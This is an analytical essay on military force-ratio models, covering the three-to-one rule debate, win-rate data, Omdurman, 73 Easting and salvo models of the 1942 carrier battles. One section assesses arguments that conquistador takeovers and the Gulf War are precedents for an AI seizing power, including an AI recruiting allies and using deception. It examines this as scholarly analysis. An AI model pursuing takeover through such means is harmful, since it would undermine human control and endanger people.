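The political scientist John Mearsheimer began the dispute in 1982 with the article *Why the Soviets Can't Win Quickly in Central Europe*. Many people then expected the Warsaw Pact to overrun NATO's conventional forces in a short war. Mearsheimer thought a surprise attack was unlikely, the Pact would mobilise too slowly, and fighting in West Germany's built-up areas would slow an advance. The Pact had more forces overall, but it needed an overwhelming advantage at particular points on the front to break through, and Mearsheimer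 applied the three-to-one rule to those points. He argued that the Pact would struggle to get that advantage if NATO mobilised in time and moved its reserves to the threatened points.

Joshua Epstein, a military analyst, objected to the rule and to judging the balance by counting forces before the war. Such a count leaves out how quickly each side loses troops, when it slows down and how much ground it gives up. In his alternative, the Adaptive Dynamic Model, the attacker presses harder when its losses are below the rate it will tolerate and eases off when they are above it. The defender withdraws faster when its losses are too high. Withdrawing gives up ground but reduces the fighting, and therefore the losses on both sides.

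In the simplest form of Epstein's model, the exchange ratio is a fixed input. If the attacker loses 1.5 soldiers for each defender lost, it needs a force ratio of 1.5 to 1 in a fight to the end; if it loses three, it needs three to one. The losses each side will tolerate determine how long the war lasts and how much territory changes hands, but they do not affect this threshold. The model therefore lets the defender trade territory for time, which the three-to-one rule ignores. But its user still has to estimate the exchange ratio before the war, and that estimate largely determines which side runs out of troops first in the model.

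Epstein also cited Trevor Dupuy's battle data against the rule, and Mearsheimer questioned the data and Dupuy's conclusions in reply, according to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016). Dupuy defended his research in *Combat Data and the 3:1 Rule* in the summer of 1989, and the editors of the journal *International Security* then closed the debate. This account comes from an institute that continues Dupuy's work and sides with him.

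Dupuy agreed that defenders have an advantage. He estimated that terrain and preparation multiply a defender's strength by between 1.3 and a little over 3, with even a hasty defence in gentle, partly wooded country adding more than 50 per cent. On those figures, an attacker needs roughly three to one against the strongest positions and less against most others.

### From one sector to the whole front

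Much of the disagreement came from applying a local rule to a front hundreds of kilometres long. Davis worked out how the local rule relates to the whole front, using the square law for convenience. His main assumption is that the attacker concentrates on a few sectors and uses small forces to tie down the defender elsewhere.

Suppose the defender has 30 units, with ten in reserve and two in each of ten sectors. The attacker also keeps a third of its army in reserve. In eight quiet sectors, it deploys two thirds of the defender's strength, which takes about 11 units. It needs 12 more to reach three to one in the other two sectors. Including its reserve, the attacker needs 34 units, so an overall ratio of only 1.13 to 1 is enough to create a local ratio of three to one.

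If both armies are to lose the same fraction of their total strength, the attacker needs more units, about 49, or 1.6 to 1 overall. This gives it 5.5 to 1 in the two main sectors. It needs more than three to one there because those sectors contain 45 per cent of its army but only 13 per cent of the defender's, so the same local loss rate removes a larger fraction of the attacker's total strength. This is Davis's nominal case. His other cases range from 1.2 to 1 overall, in which the attacker takes greater risks, to 2.1 to 1, in which the defender has partly anticipated where the main attack will come.

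Estimates of the Warsaw Pact's overall advantage in the mid-to-late 1980s ranged from 1.5:1 to 2.2:1. Davis remarks that this makes the debate easy to understand, since the estimates overlap the range in which his model's result changes. With an overall advantage of 2:1, the attacker in the example above could achieve a ratio of more than 7:1 in its two chosen sectors. NATO could therefore be in danger even if the three-to-one rule were exactly right for each sector.

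NATO's speed of response mattered more. If a battle ends before the defender can move troops, the attacker keeps the advantage of concentrating its forces. If it lasts long enough for both sides to send everything to the main sectors, the break-even ratio for the whole front returns to three to one. A commander can usually shift troops quickly within one sector, so Davis thinks the same ratio may hold for battalions, brigades, divisions and corps. Moving troops between sectors takes much longer, especially when different nations hold different parts of the front, as they did in West Germany.

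This is also why Mearsheimer's argument depended so heavily on his claims about warning and mobilisation. A critic who rejected them could accept the three-to-one rule and still expect a Soviet victory. White (2017), in *Mearsheimer's Folly*, judged some of Mearsheimer's bold statements about NATO's capability to be clearly wrong, though no war ever tested either view.

In mobile fighting where neither side benefits from prepared positions, an attacker who concentrates on 30 per cent of the front can break even with only 84 per cent of the defender's total strength. Davis's results depend on the square law, which has done poorly in most historical tests. But concentration raises the attacker's local force ratio whether or not that law holds, because the arithmetic that turned 1.13 to 1 overall into three to one locally used no attrition law.

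### How often attackers have won

Christopher Lawrence of the Dupuy Institute checked the US Army's version against the institute's databases. The Dupuy Institute's 2019 post on its 752-case database uses 672 engagements between 1904 and 1991 for which both the force ratio and the outcome are known. Of these, 576 come from the Second World War, and Lawrence (2019), in *The World War II Cases from the Division-level Database*, gives their results separately. The table shows how often the attacker won, with the number of cases in brackets:

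| Attackers per defender | All engagements, 1904–1991 | Second World War |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25–0.49 | 22% (9) | 22% (9) |
| 0.50–0.99 | 42% (77) | 30% (50) |
| 1.00–1.49 | 55% (150) | 55% (128) |
| 1.50–1.99 | 59% (123) | 61% (117) |
| 2.00–2.49 | 71% (56) | 73% (48) |
| 2.50–2.99 | 83% (53) | 82% (44) |
| 3.00–3.49 | 69% (48) | 76% (41) |
| 3.50–3.98 | 77% (30) | 85% (26) |
| 4.06–5.87 | 65% (66) | 68% (59) |
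| 6.06–7.90 | 88% (17) | 87% (15) |
| 8.20–17.87 | 100% (22) | 100% (20) |

The larger set also contains two failed attacks at 0.2 to 1. The published rows add up to 653 and 557 cases, apparently because they leave out attacks above about 18 to 1.

Attackers won more than half the time at every force ratio above 1 to 1. In the 101 engagements between 2.5 and 3.5 to 1, they won about 76 per cent. Defenders won less than 24 per cent, because some attacks ended in draws. The Army's claim about what has happened "historically" does not fit this record. The manual's "equivalent strength" could mean more than headcount, but then the claim would need different data to support it.

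Historical battles also give little support to RAND's version. At a force ratio of three to one, equal fractional losses mean that the attacker loses three men for each defender lost. Lawrence found only one engagement near both ratios among 243 battles from 1600 to 1900, and only one among 628 later engagements. The earlier result means little, because only 12 of the 243 battles had force ratios between 2.5 and 3.5 to 1, whereas roughly a hundred of the later engagements did. Another problem with the earlier set is that its casualty counts include prisoners. A beaten army often loses many men to capture after the outcome is settled, which lowers the attacker's relative losses in the battles it wins.

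### What the win rates imply about m

Logistic curves fitted to the midpoints of the rows give an m of about 0.9 for all the engagements and slightly more than 1 for the Second World War. An attacker has an even chance of winning at force ratios of about 1 to 1 and 1.1 to 1 respectively. On both curves, the chance rises to about 65 per cent at two to one and about 90 per cent at ten to one.

Hwang's estimate for the Second World War, 3.42, was much higher, but he based it on combat-power scores, whereas these ratios are based on numbers of men. This change of measure probably explains much of the difference between his two samples. He also allowed for the quality of particular armies, which is not included in the simple curves here.

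The quality of the armies makes a large difference. In the fighting around Kharkov and Kursk in 1943, according to the Dupuy Institute's figures, German attacks at about 1.9 to 1 or better succeeded in all 21 cases, while Soviet attacks between 1.9 and 2.9 to 1 succeeded in five of nine. Numbers appear to matter less when the two armies are combined than they did for either army alone, because Soviet commanders needed a large numerical advantage to get results that German commanders could get with a small one.

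In the institute's 116 engagements from western Europe in 1944, where it considers the armies to have been about equally competent, the attacker's success rate rises much more steeply with the force ratio. All five attacks at roughly equal numbers or worse failed. Attackers succeeded in 79 per cent of 48 cases between 1.15 and 1.88 to 1, in 90 per cent of 21 cases between 1.95 and 2.56 to 1, and in all 42 cases at 2.71 to 1 or more. A curve fitted to these results has an m of about 5, with a standard error of about 1.4, and gives an attacker with a two-to-one edge about a 94 per cent chance of success. The attacker still needs an edge of more than 10 per cent for an even chance. The table counts an advance as a success, a generous standard that may account for some of the difference.

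The 49 Civil War battles in the institute's data come closest to the three-to-one rule. The two armies had similar weapons, training and doctrine. Attackers won five of the 14 battles fought at force ratios between 1.0 and 1.5 to 1, and three of the six fought just above two to one. The fitted break-even ratio is about 2.2 to 1, with m at 1.7, but the sample is too small to estimate either number precisely.

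### Why commanders attacked

The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) shows why win rates should not be read as the effect of numbers. In 51 engagements from the Arab–Israeli wars, outnumbered attackers won 13 of 17 battles, while attackers with between three and six times the defender's strength won only three of 11. Israeli forces, which were much more effective than their opponents, carried out 16 of the 17 outnumbered attacks, so the higher win rate is not evidence that having fewer troops helps. The other outnumbered attack, by Iraqi forces at Tel el Hara in October 1973, failed badly.

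Commanders also choose when to attack, and this distorts win rates in the same way as the choice to accept or refuse battle. An army with equal numbers will usually attack only if it has better troops, achieved surprise, or caught the defender unprepared. Attackers can then win more than half of the recorded battles at equal numbers, even if an ordinary army needs three to one against a prepared defender. The Dupuy Institute gives this as one reason its 243 battles from 1600 to 1900 show so little effect of numbers. Outnumbered attackers won 54 per cent of them, and the fitted m is only about 0.2, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

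The same win rates can therefore refute the Army's claim about how often defenders have won, which the tables measure directly, without refuting the planning rule. A general deciding whether to attack tomorrow with equal numbers needs to know how his own army would do, and the successes of others who had special reasons to attack are poor evidence of that. Lawrence himself accepts that the rule of thumb is "not completely without value".

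Selection probably affects the higher ratios as well. A commander who gathers five times the enemy's strength often does so because the enemy is well dug in, which would help to explain why attackers won less often at 4–6 to 1 than at 2.5–3 to 1. Another reason is that some of these engagements were only probes, in which a battalion advanced but the count included the whole force. When the institute removed 102 limited actions of various kinds, the win rate rose from 65 to 73 per cent at 4–6 to 1 and from 55 to 62 per cent at 1.0–1.5 to 1.

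Attackers won every engagement at the highest force ratios in the table, but few of the defending armies could still offer much resistance. A list in the comments under Lawrence's post covers 44 engagements at more than eight to one. Twenty-six come from the street fighting in Manila in 1945, and several others were mopping-up operations around Paris and the Channel ports. Only a handful, such as the Egyptian crossing of the Suez Canal in 1973, were significant combat operations. In most of the rest, the defender had already lost the larger battle.

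## Lopsided battles: Omdurman and 73 Easting

The armies in the Dupuy Institute's records mostly had comparable weapons. When one side's weapons are far better, a smaller army can destroy a larger one with almost no losses, and people who expect a lead in AI to be decisive sometimes point to such battles. We can use each of Lanchester's laws to estimate from the losses how large the advantage in quality must have been under that law.

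### Omdurman

On 2 September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army of 25,800 under Herbert Kitchener fought the army of the Mahdist State near Omdurman, Sudan. Estimates of the Mahdist force range from 35,000 to 50,000. Kitchener's men had modern rifles, Maxim machine guns, 52 quick-firing artillery pieces and a dozen gunboats on the Nile, while the Mahdists had spears and older rifles. The artillery opened fire at about 2,750 metres. About 16,000 Mahdists advanced in the first attack. About 4,000 of them fell, and none got closer than 50 metres to the British line. By noon about 12,000 Mahdists were dead and 13,000 wounded. Kitchener lost 47 dead and 382 wounded.

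Under the linear law, the quality ratio is the exchange ratio, so each of Kitchener's soldiers was worth 25,000/429, or 58, Mahdists. Under the square law, we multiply this by the ratio of the Mahdists' average strength to Kitchener's, where each army's average is the midpoint between its starting and final numbers. The result is 85 if 50,000 Mahdists fought and 51 if 35,000 did.

The two laws therefore give roughly similar estimates of quality, but different estimates of how many men the Mahdists would have needed to offset it. To break even, they would have needed 1.5 million men under the linear law but only 238,000 under the square law, because under the square law a ninefold advantage in numbers offsets a quality ratio of 85.

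The square-law figure also assumes that every Mahdist could fight at once, but they attacked in stages. One brigade of 3,000 men, attacked by about 15,000, took most of Kitchener's losses. If the Mahdists had attacked in three equal waves, one after another, a quality ratio of 28 would explain the same casualties.

Four other battles in the same war show how unstable these estimates are. The table counts killed and wounded but not prisoners, and uses midpoints where the numbers are uncertain.

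| Battle | Better-armed side | Mahdists | Casualties | Quality, linear law | Quality, square law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Klea, 1885 | 1,400 | 3,000 | 168 against over 1,100 | over 6 | over 12 |
| Ferkeh, 1896 | 9,250 | 3,500 | 102 against 1,650 | 16 | 5 |
| Atbara, April 1898 | 14,000 | 15,000 | 568 against 3,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Omdurman, September 1898 | 25,800 | 42,500 | 429 against 25,000 | 58 | 68 |
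| Umm Diwaykarat, 1899 | 8,000 | 10,000 | 26 against 1,000 | 38 | 46 |

The quality ratio rose more than tenfold between Atbara in April 1898 and Omdurman in September, although each side had much the same weapons in both battles. Kitchener's troops had to storm a fortified camp at Atbara, while the Mahdists charged across an open plain at Omdurman. Quality in the equations therefore includes how each side chose to use its weapons.

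### 73 Easting

The battle of 73 Easting, named after a line on the map, lasted a few hours on 26 February 1991, during the American-led Coalition's campaign to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) describes how three US cavalry troops, with 68 armoured vehicles between them, ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite force, in a sandstorm. The leading troop had nine M1 tanks and 12 lighter Bradley vehicles. In about 40 minutes it destroyed 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles.

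The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, essentially all they had, and about 600 men. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley and killed one American, and the Americans apparently hit a second vehicle of their own by mistake. The Americans' thermal sights gave them a range advantage of more than 1,600 metres in the storm, and 85 per cent of their shots hit, at distances of up to 2,000 metres.

These losses imply a quality ratio of 113 under the linear law and 95 under the square law. The break-even forces are about 7,700 and 660 Iraqi vehicles respectively. But all these numbers depend on a single destroyed Bradley. Counting the second vehicle as well would halve both ratios. With only one loss to estimate from, the 95 per cent range for the linear-law ratio runs from about 20 to 4,500. At Medina Ridge the next day, an American brigade killed 340 Iraqis without a single casualty, so both laws give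 an infinite ratio.

Extremely one-sided battles are therefore a poor way to measure an advantage. They show that the advantage was large, but the fewer losses the winner suffers, the less those losses show about how large it was.

### What the Iraqi errors cost

According to Biddle, every published prewar forecast of Coalition losses was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten. The fighting killed 240 of 795,000 Coalition troops, less than a tenth of the Israeli loss rate in 1967. Historical analogies also gave estimates that were too high. The Coalition lost about 40 armoured vehicles, but it would have lost between 160 and 8,000 if the surviving Iraqi tanks had done as well as Arab tanks did in 1967, or as German tanks did against a British offensive in 1944.

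Biddle argued that neither superior technology, the usual explanation, nor Iraqi incompetence, its main rival, was enough to explain the result. US Marines in 1960s tanks without thermal sights lost fewer tanks than the Army did with the latest model, even though some of the Iraqi armoured divisions they attacked fought back. At the US Army's National Training Center, a resident force that imitates T-72 units usually beats visiting units equipped with the latest American tanks. Earlier armies had been about as unskilled as Iraq's without suffering such a result.

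His own explanation is that advanced weapons made mistakes more damaging. The Republican Guard had piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles were visible from thousands of metres away and did not stop American shells. The Iraqi outposts also gave no warning. After weeks of bombing, many crews had left their vehicles, which were the main targets from the air. When the first tanks exploded, these crews apparently thought it was another air raid and stayed in their shelters.

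A well-handled defence would have removed both opportunities. A tank in a properly dug position sits entirely below ground, with only its commander looking out, and drives up a ramp to shoot once it has a target. Attackers with thermal sights cannot detect it until they are close enough for the defender to see them too. Crews who know an attack is coming can be back in their vehicles in time.

Biddle tested this with a computer simulation of the battle, changing one or two things at a time:

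| American technology | Iraqi errors | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| As in the battle | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| As in the battle | Poor positions only | about 2 |
| As in the battle | No warning only | 5 |
| As in the battle | None | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions only | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |
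| As in the battle, but the US force arrives strung out | Poor positions and no warning | over 25 |

Correcting the lack of warning alone made no difference, and correcting the positions alone raised American losses from two vehicles to five. If the two corrections acted independently, correcting both should also have raised losses to about five, whether their effects are added or multiplied. Losses instead rose to almost 50, because either error alone gave the attackers all the opportunity they needed.

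Iraqi losses fell from 86 vehicles in the base case to about 30 with an error-free defence, and the exchange ratio fell from 43 Iraqi vehicles per American vehicle to 0.6. Under the linear law, this implies that American quality fell by a factor of about 70, even though the Americans used the same equipment in the same way. This is a serious problem for any model that describes a capability gap with one number. Hirshleifer's effectiveness coefficient, for example, cannot reproduce the change because it would have to depend on the opponent's conduct.

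The simulation assumes American standards of performance wherever the user does not introduce an error, so the "error-free" Iraqis are in effect American-quality troops with Iraqi equipment. The US Army's own runs did not show such a jump in losses when the defenders improved. Biddle attributes the difference to the Army's assumption that Iraqi turrets stayed above ground, so the most important result depends partly on how deeply the Iraqi tanks are assumed to be dug in.

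He also concluded that new weapons may hardly change the outcome between equally skilled armies. None of the eight runs tests this, because none combines an error-free defence with older American technology. The Americans had fewer vehicles than the defenders and were attacking prepared positions. Without their technological advantage, they might have lost all 68 vehicles and destroyed far fewer than 30. The results for all eight runs are average losses, so they don't give a probability of victory either.

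### The critics

Biddle (1997), *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, summarises and answers published replies from four analysts. Daryl Press thought that either superior technology or superior skill alone would have produced a rout. He cited Burqan as an example of skill, because poorly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack there without loss. His example for technology was Wadi al-Batin, where T-72s hit American M1 tanks at very short range but failed to penetrate their armour.

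Biddle replied that defenders have often repelled attacks with few losses, so Burqan is weak evidence about the attacks on prepared positions that made up most of the ground war. At Wadi al-Batin, he counted 76 destroyed T-72s that had scored between four and 11 hits in total, which is poor shooting. The hits from the side or rear did penetrate, and the Americans lost four M1s there.

Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts objected to drawing general lessons from one brief battle and attributed the victory to the Coalition's better situational awareness. Thomas Keaney, as Biddle reads him, implied that air technology mattered most. Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, later argued, however, that air power was neither sufficient nor necessary, and that the American and British ground troops were overwhelmingly superior in both training and equipment.

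Press and Biddle disagree partly because they asked different questions. Press wanted to explain a one-sided victory, while Biddle wanted to explain why losses were far below those of earlier one-sided victories. Biddle noted that the Coalition's victory had surprised nobody. Press's question is the relevant one for the odds of victory, and his claim that either advantage would have sufficed is still plausible. The Americans lost many more vehicles in the simulated battles without thermal sights, but those results don't show that Iraq would have kept Kuwait.

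In the same reply, Biddle went further than in his original article. He suspected that the result would have been quite similar if the Iraqis had had American equipment but used it no better than they used their own. If he is right, a battle can be this lopsided without a technological gap when both sides have very lethal weapons and only one side uses them well.

### When the better-armed side lost

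At Isandlwana in 1879, 15,000 Zulus armed mainly with spears destroyed a British force of over 1,800 with rifles and artillery. The Zulus outnumbered the British by 8.3 to 1, so the British needed a quality ratio of 8.3 to break even under the linear law and 69 under the square law. With the quality ratios from Omdurman, 1,800 soldiers could have held off about 105,000 opponents under the linear law, but only 13,000 to 17,000 under the square law. The square law therefore predicts a close battle. This is weak evidence for the law, because the British at Isandlwana had single-shot rifles and no machine guns.

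At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army routed an invading Italian force that it outnumbered several times over. Many of the Ethiopians had modern rifles, and the Italian columns had lost touch with one another. The Mahdists had also destroyed an Egyptian army under a British general in 1883 and taken Khartoum in 1885. Omdurman alone is therefore a poor guide to the weapons of the period, because it came at the end of a war that began with defeats for the better-armed side.

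In *Winning Without Technological Advantage*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, Tollast and Watling (2026) also warn against generalising from defeats like Isandlwana. They argue that such a loss often results from a commander's errors and is weak evidence about the wider campaign, which the Zulus lost. That is fair for the Zulu war, but Adwa ended the Italian invasion and kept Ethiopia independent.

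An unbiased estimate of how often better-armed armies win would require listing every battle in which one side had clearly better weapons, and judging the weapons without regard to the result. Historians remember Omdurman and Isandlwana because the results were extreme, so a list of famous battles overstates how often the better-armed side wins overwhelmingly or loses disastrously. Ordinary cases, such as a skirmish that the side with better rifles won with moderate losses, matter most for the estimate. If better-armed armies won nine times in ten, it would take about 140 independent battles to measure that rate to within 5 percentage points. Battles in the same war share commanders, weapons and terrain, so they are not independent and more would be needed.

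Even the first step, judging which side had the better weapons, is difficult. Tollast and Watling discuss Operation Goodwood, a failed British-led offensive in Normandy in 1944. The historian Max Hastings considered the German ground forces better equipped, weapon for weapon. In a later book, Biddle found that the Germans had no technical edge that could counter the Allied superiority in artillery, armour and aircraft. Historians also disagree about whether the German MG42 machine gun, which Allied soldiers feared, was much better in practice than the slower but more accurate British Bren gun. If experts cannot agree about one of the most closely studied campaigns in history, a list of hundreds of battles will contain many doubtful entries.

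### Conquistadors and the Gulf War as models for AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the risks of AI, wrote *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) in response to people who thought that nobody could take over the world without more power than everybody else combined. He offered three counterexamples from the early sixteenth century: the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires and the Portuguese capture of ports around the Indian Ocean. He added that he was not a historian and that such cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI.

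The conclusion depends heavily on whom we count. For the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, Kokotajlo gives Hernán Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. If we count only the Spaniards, who made up about 1 per cent of their side, they were outnumbered by at least 80 to 1, which implies a quality ratio of at least 80 under the linear law and 6,400 under the square law. If we count the allies, the two sides may have been about equal in number, in which case the result requires no advantage in quality.

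Smallpox is another possible explanation, but it is hard to express as a force ratio because it killed many people on every side and added to the chaos. For the Inca case, Kokotajlo counts 168 soldiers under Francisco Pizarro. An Inca army of about 40,000 was nearby, but instead of fighting it, Pizarro ambushed and captured the emperor, Atahualpa. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a history textbook chapter, lists causes that historians have combined, including Spanish boldness, firearms and horses, and divisions within the two empires.

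After a critic pressed him on this, Kokotajlo accepted that such a takeover requires a region already in disarray, but he thought such disarray was relatively common. His point that an AI could recruit allies as the Spaniards did is reasonable, but it changes the claim. The cases then support the idea that a small group can win through politics and deception, and are much weaker evidence of how much an advantage in weapons helps.

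In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the Coalition's advantage over Iraq, which he put at a few decades of military technology. The gap between individual weapons could be smaller, since the T-72 entered service only about a dozen years before the M1A1, the newest American tank in the war. The table gives very rough gaps for each comparison.

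| Comparison | Gap in technology |
|---|---|
| Spain against the Aztecs and Incas | about 200 years for cannon, over 2,000 for iron |
| Kitchener against the Mahdists | about 20 years for rifles, centuries for spears |
| The Coalition against Iraq | about 12 years for tanks, 20 to 30 overall |
| The AI lead under discussion | a few months to three years |

For a lead of one to three years to be worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary military progress, technology would have to advance between seven and 30 times as fast as it did before 1991. Aschenbrenner expects something like this once AI does the research. His comparison therefore depends on how fast a lead would grow, and the Gulf War provides no evidence about that. The historical gaps are also too large to help anyone choose between the models, which differ most when one side's advantage is 10 per cent or two to one.

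The comparison also leaves out skill. The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018) similarly criticises a Chinese military encyclopedia for omitting the superior training of Coalition soldiers from its lessons of the war, which include air attack, electronic warfare and logistics. If Biddle is right, an AI lead would help most against an opponent who makes exploitable errors. The leader might still benefit more than the Coalition did in 1991, because a sufficiently advanced AI could supply skill as well as weapons and could search for errors that no human attacker would find. Biddle also acknowledged that future weapons might invalidate conclusions drawn from those of 1991.

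A lead also has to last long enough to be useful. Tollast and Watling report that Russia has been modernising its weapons, often using data from fighting advanced British equipment in Ukraine. They also report that Russia now has some capabilities for which Europe has no equivalent or clear counter. Their study appeared in May 2026, just over four years after the full-scale invasion. Iraq had no comparable chance to learn, because the ground campaign of 1991 lasted four days.

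## The carrier battles of 1942: salvo models and the first strike

At 73 Easting, the American crews could see through the sandstorm and opened fire before most of the Iraqis knew they were there. In Lanchester's equations, both sides wear each other down continuously, so a side that starts shooting a few minutes early gains only a few minutes' worth of enemy losses. Aircraft carriers and missile ships, however, deliver most of their striking power in one blow, and a ship that the enemy hits first may never deliver it.

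The size of each salvo affects the outcome even when both sides fire at the same moment. Suppose one fleet is twice as strong as the other. With continuous fire, it destroys the weaker fleet and keeps 87 per cent of its strength. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, Hughes (1992) describes a case that the US naval officer Bradley Fiske worked out in 1905, in which each salvo destroys enemy strength equal to a tenth of the firing fleet's own. The stronger fleet then keeps 84 per cent. If one salvo can destroy as much as the firing fleet's whole strength, the stronger fleet keeps only 50 per cent, because the weaker one fires a full salvo before it is destroyed.

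The carriers of 1942 were close to that last case. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, found that one carrier's aircraft could put about one enemy carrier out of action. In that year's four big carrier battles, air strikes disabled 13 of the 23 carriers engaged. Later, warships came to rely less on guns and more on guided missiles, such as the Exocets that Argentina used against British ships in 1982. *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* (Armstrong, 2005) gives this change as the reason for modelling separate salvoes instead of continuous streams of shells.

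### Attack minus defence

Unlike a shell, a missile or a bomber can be shot down on its way, so the model needs a term for defence. Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, used such a model to compare the worth of different kinds of warship. If A and B are the numbers of ships on each side, one exchange of salvoes puts these numbers out of action:

ΔB = (αA − zB) / x

ΔA = (βB − yA) / w

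Striking power (α for A's ships, β for B's) is the number of well-aimed missiles each ship fires in a salvo. Defensive power (y and z) is the number of incoming missiles each ship can stop. Staying power (w and x) is the number of hits that put one ship out of action. Sinking it usually takes two to four times as many hits. Each side's losses must be between zero and the number of ships it has. A U.S. Naval Institute article (1991) credits Jeffrey Cares, one of Hughes's students, with a law that expresses the same idea, in which damage depends on the attacker's pulse minus the defender's actions, divided by staying power.

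Suppose two fleets of three ships each meet. Every ship fires four missiles, stops two incoming ones and can take one hit but not two. Each fleet fires 12 missiles and stops six, so six hit each fleet and put all three of its ships out of action. If one fleet fires first, it does the same damage and takes no return fire.

The table changes one number at a time. Its last column gives the force ratio at which a fleet that fires second loses the same fraction of its ships as its opponent.

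| Change to every ship | Ships each side loses, 3 against 3, firing together | Break-even ratio when firing second |
|---|---|---|
| None (fires 4, stops 2, 2 hits to disable) | 3 | 1.37 |
| Stops 0 | 3 | 2.41 |
| Stops 1 | 3 | 1.72 |
| Stops 3 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| Stops 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 hit to disable | 3 | 1.55 |
| 3 hits to disable | 2 | 1.27 |

One extra interception per ship halves the losses, and two eliminate them. In every row, a fleet of three ships that fires first at an equal fleet takes no losses.

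To find the break-even ratio, let k be striking power divided by staying power, and e defensive power divided by staying power. For each ship in the fleet that fires first, the other fleet has r ships. The first strike disables k − er of them and leaves (1 + e)r − k, which fire back and disable k[(1 + e)r − k] − e. If we set the fractions lost equal, most of the terms cancel and we get

(1 + e)r − k = 1/r

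Without defence, e is zero and r is slightly more than k. If each ship can destroy ten undefended enemies, a fleet must outnumber its enemy by just over ten to one to absorb a first strike and still break even.

Armstrong (2013), in *The Salvo Combat Model with a Sequential Exchange of Fire*, puts the value of firing first at 1.74 to 1 for the case in the bottom row. His equations give 1.27 to 1, so the larger figure is probably an error.

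With the original ships, a fleet with a 10 per cent edge in numbers, 11 against 10, wins a simultaneous exchange but has only two ships left afloat and fighting. A fleet with a two-to-one or ten-to-one edge wins without loss. If the smaller fleet fires first, the fleet of 11 loses nine ships, and its two survivors cannot get a missile through. A fleet of 20 facing 10 still loses nothing, because it can stop all 40 missiles fired at it. Without defences, those missiles would disable all 20 ships.

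Hughes also showed that if A has twice as many ships as B, each of B's ships needs twice the striking power, defensive power and staying power to match them. He found no consistent ranking among those three qualities, and greater numbers were the only advantage that helped in nearly every case. He called a battle unstable when striking power far exceeds staying power, since the stronger side can then easily lose.

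The evidence for the model is indirect, because large fleets had not fought each other with missiles when Hughes wrote. One of his students, Thomas Beall, reproduced 14 sea battles from the two world wars with simple models of this kind, but he had to enter the actual hit rates, targets and timings, which nobody could have known beforehand. Cares ran 275 simulated missile battles in a Navy war game. The results differed from the equations mainly because some ships fired at the same target and some missiles were fired at ships already out of action.

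### Midway and Coral Sea

At Midway on 4 June 1942, three American carriers faced four Japanese ones. American search planes found the Japanese carriers more than two hours before a Japanese scout reported an American carrier. American dive bombers disabled three of the Japanese carriers within minutes. Aircraft from the fourth, the *Hiryu*, then disabled the *Yorktown*, and another American strike fatally damaged the *Hiryu* that afternoon.

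Hughes's rule of one carrier disabled per air strike reproduces this sequence of three carriers disabled, then one, then one. The match is limited evidence for the rule, because Midway was one of the four battles from which he derived it. The rule also implies that a simultaneous exchange would have disabled all three American carriers and three of the four Japanese carriers, and that if the Japanese had struck first, they would have disabled all three American carriers without losing any of their own.

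A month earlier, at the Battle of the Coral Sea, neither side had managed to strike first. According to *Battle of the Coral Sea*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2017), Admiral Nimitz knew from intelligence by early April that Japan was planning a major operation against Port Moresby in New Guinea. He could therefore position carriers in the area, but on 8 May the two fleets launched their aircraft at roughly the same time. Each had two carriers, which never came within sight of the enemy fleet. The Americans lost the *Lexington*, and the *Yorktown* was damaged. The *Shokaku* was put out of action, and the Japanese still had the *Zuikaku* but called off the invasion.

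Armstrong and Powell (2005), in *A Stochastic Salvo Model Analysis of the Battle of the Coral Sea*, asked how differently the battle might have gone. They treated each bomber as a missile that might reach its target and each fighter as an interceptor that might stop one, and they took the probabilities from the battle. Of 94 American bombers, 47 reached the Japanese fleet, which shot down two. The other 45 scored three hits. Of 66 Japanese bombers, 51 reached the American fleet, which shot down 12. The other 39 scored five hits. The defences therefore stopped 4 per cent of the American bombers that arrived and 24 per cent of the Japanese ones.

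With these inputs, the Americans lose 1.82 carriers on average and the Japanese 1.44, where a fraction stands for damage. In nine battles out of ten, the Americans lose between 1.48 and 2 carriers. Armstrong and Powell first ran a coarser analysis using whole squadrons instead of single aircraft. Its averages are similar, at 1.55 for the Americans and 1.48 for the Japanese, but the range for each side runs from no losses to both carriers. The Americans have a 54 per cent chance of losing both carriers in the squadron version, compared with 31 per cent in the single-aircraft version.

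The two ranges differ because of shared luck, like the storm that hits a whole army in Lanchester's equations. In the squadron version, all the aircraft in a squadron get through or fail together, and the battle consists of a handful of squadron attacks. Armstrong and Powell think the truth lies between the two versions, since pilots in one squadron met the same clouds and anti-aircraft fire.

Armstrong later changed the order of the attacks. The table gives average American losses, then Japanese losses, always against two Japanese carriers.

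| American carriers | Americans strike first | Simultaneous | Americans strike second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.69 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 / 1.44 | 1.82 / 1.44 | 1.82 / 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.00 / 1.98 | 1.57 / 1.98 | 1.57 / 1.01 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 2.00 | 1.29 / 2.00 | 1.29 / 1.88 |

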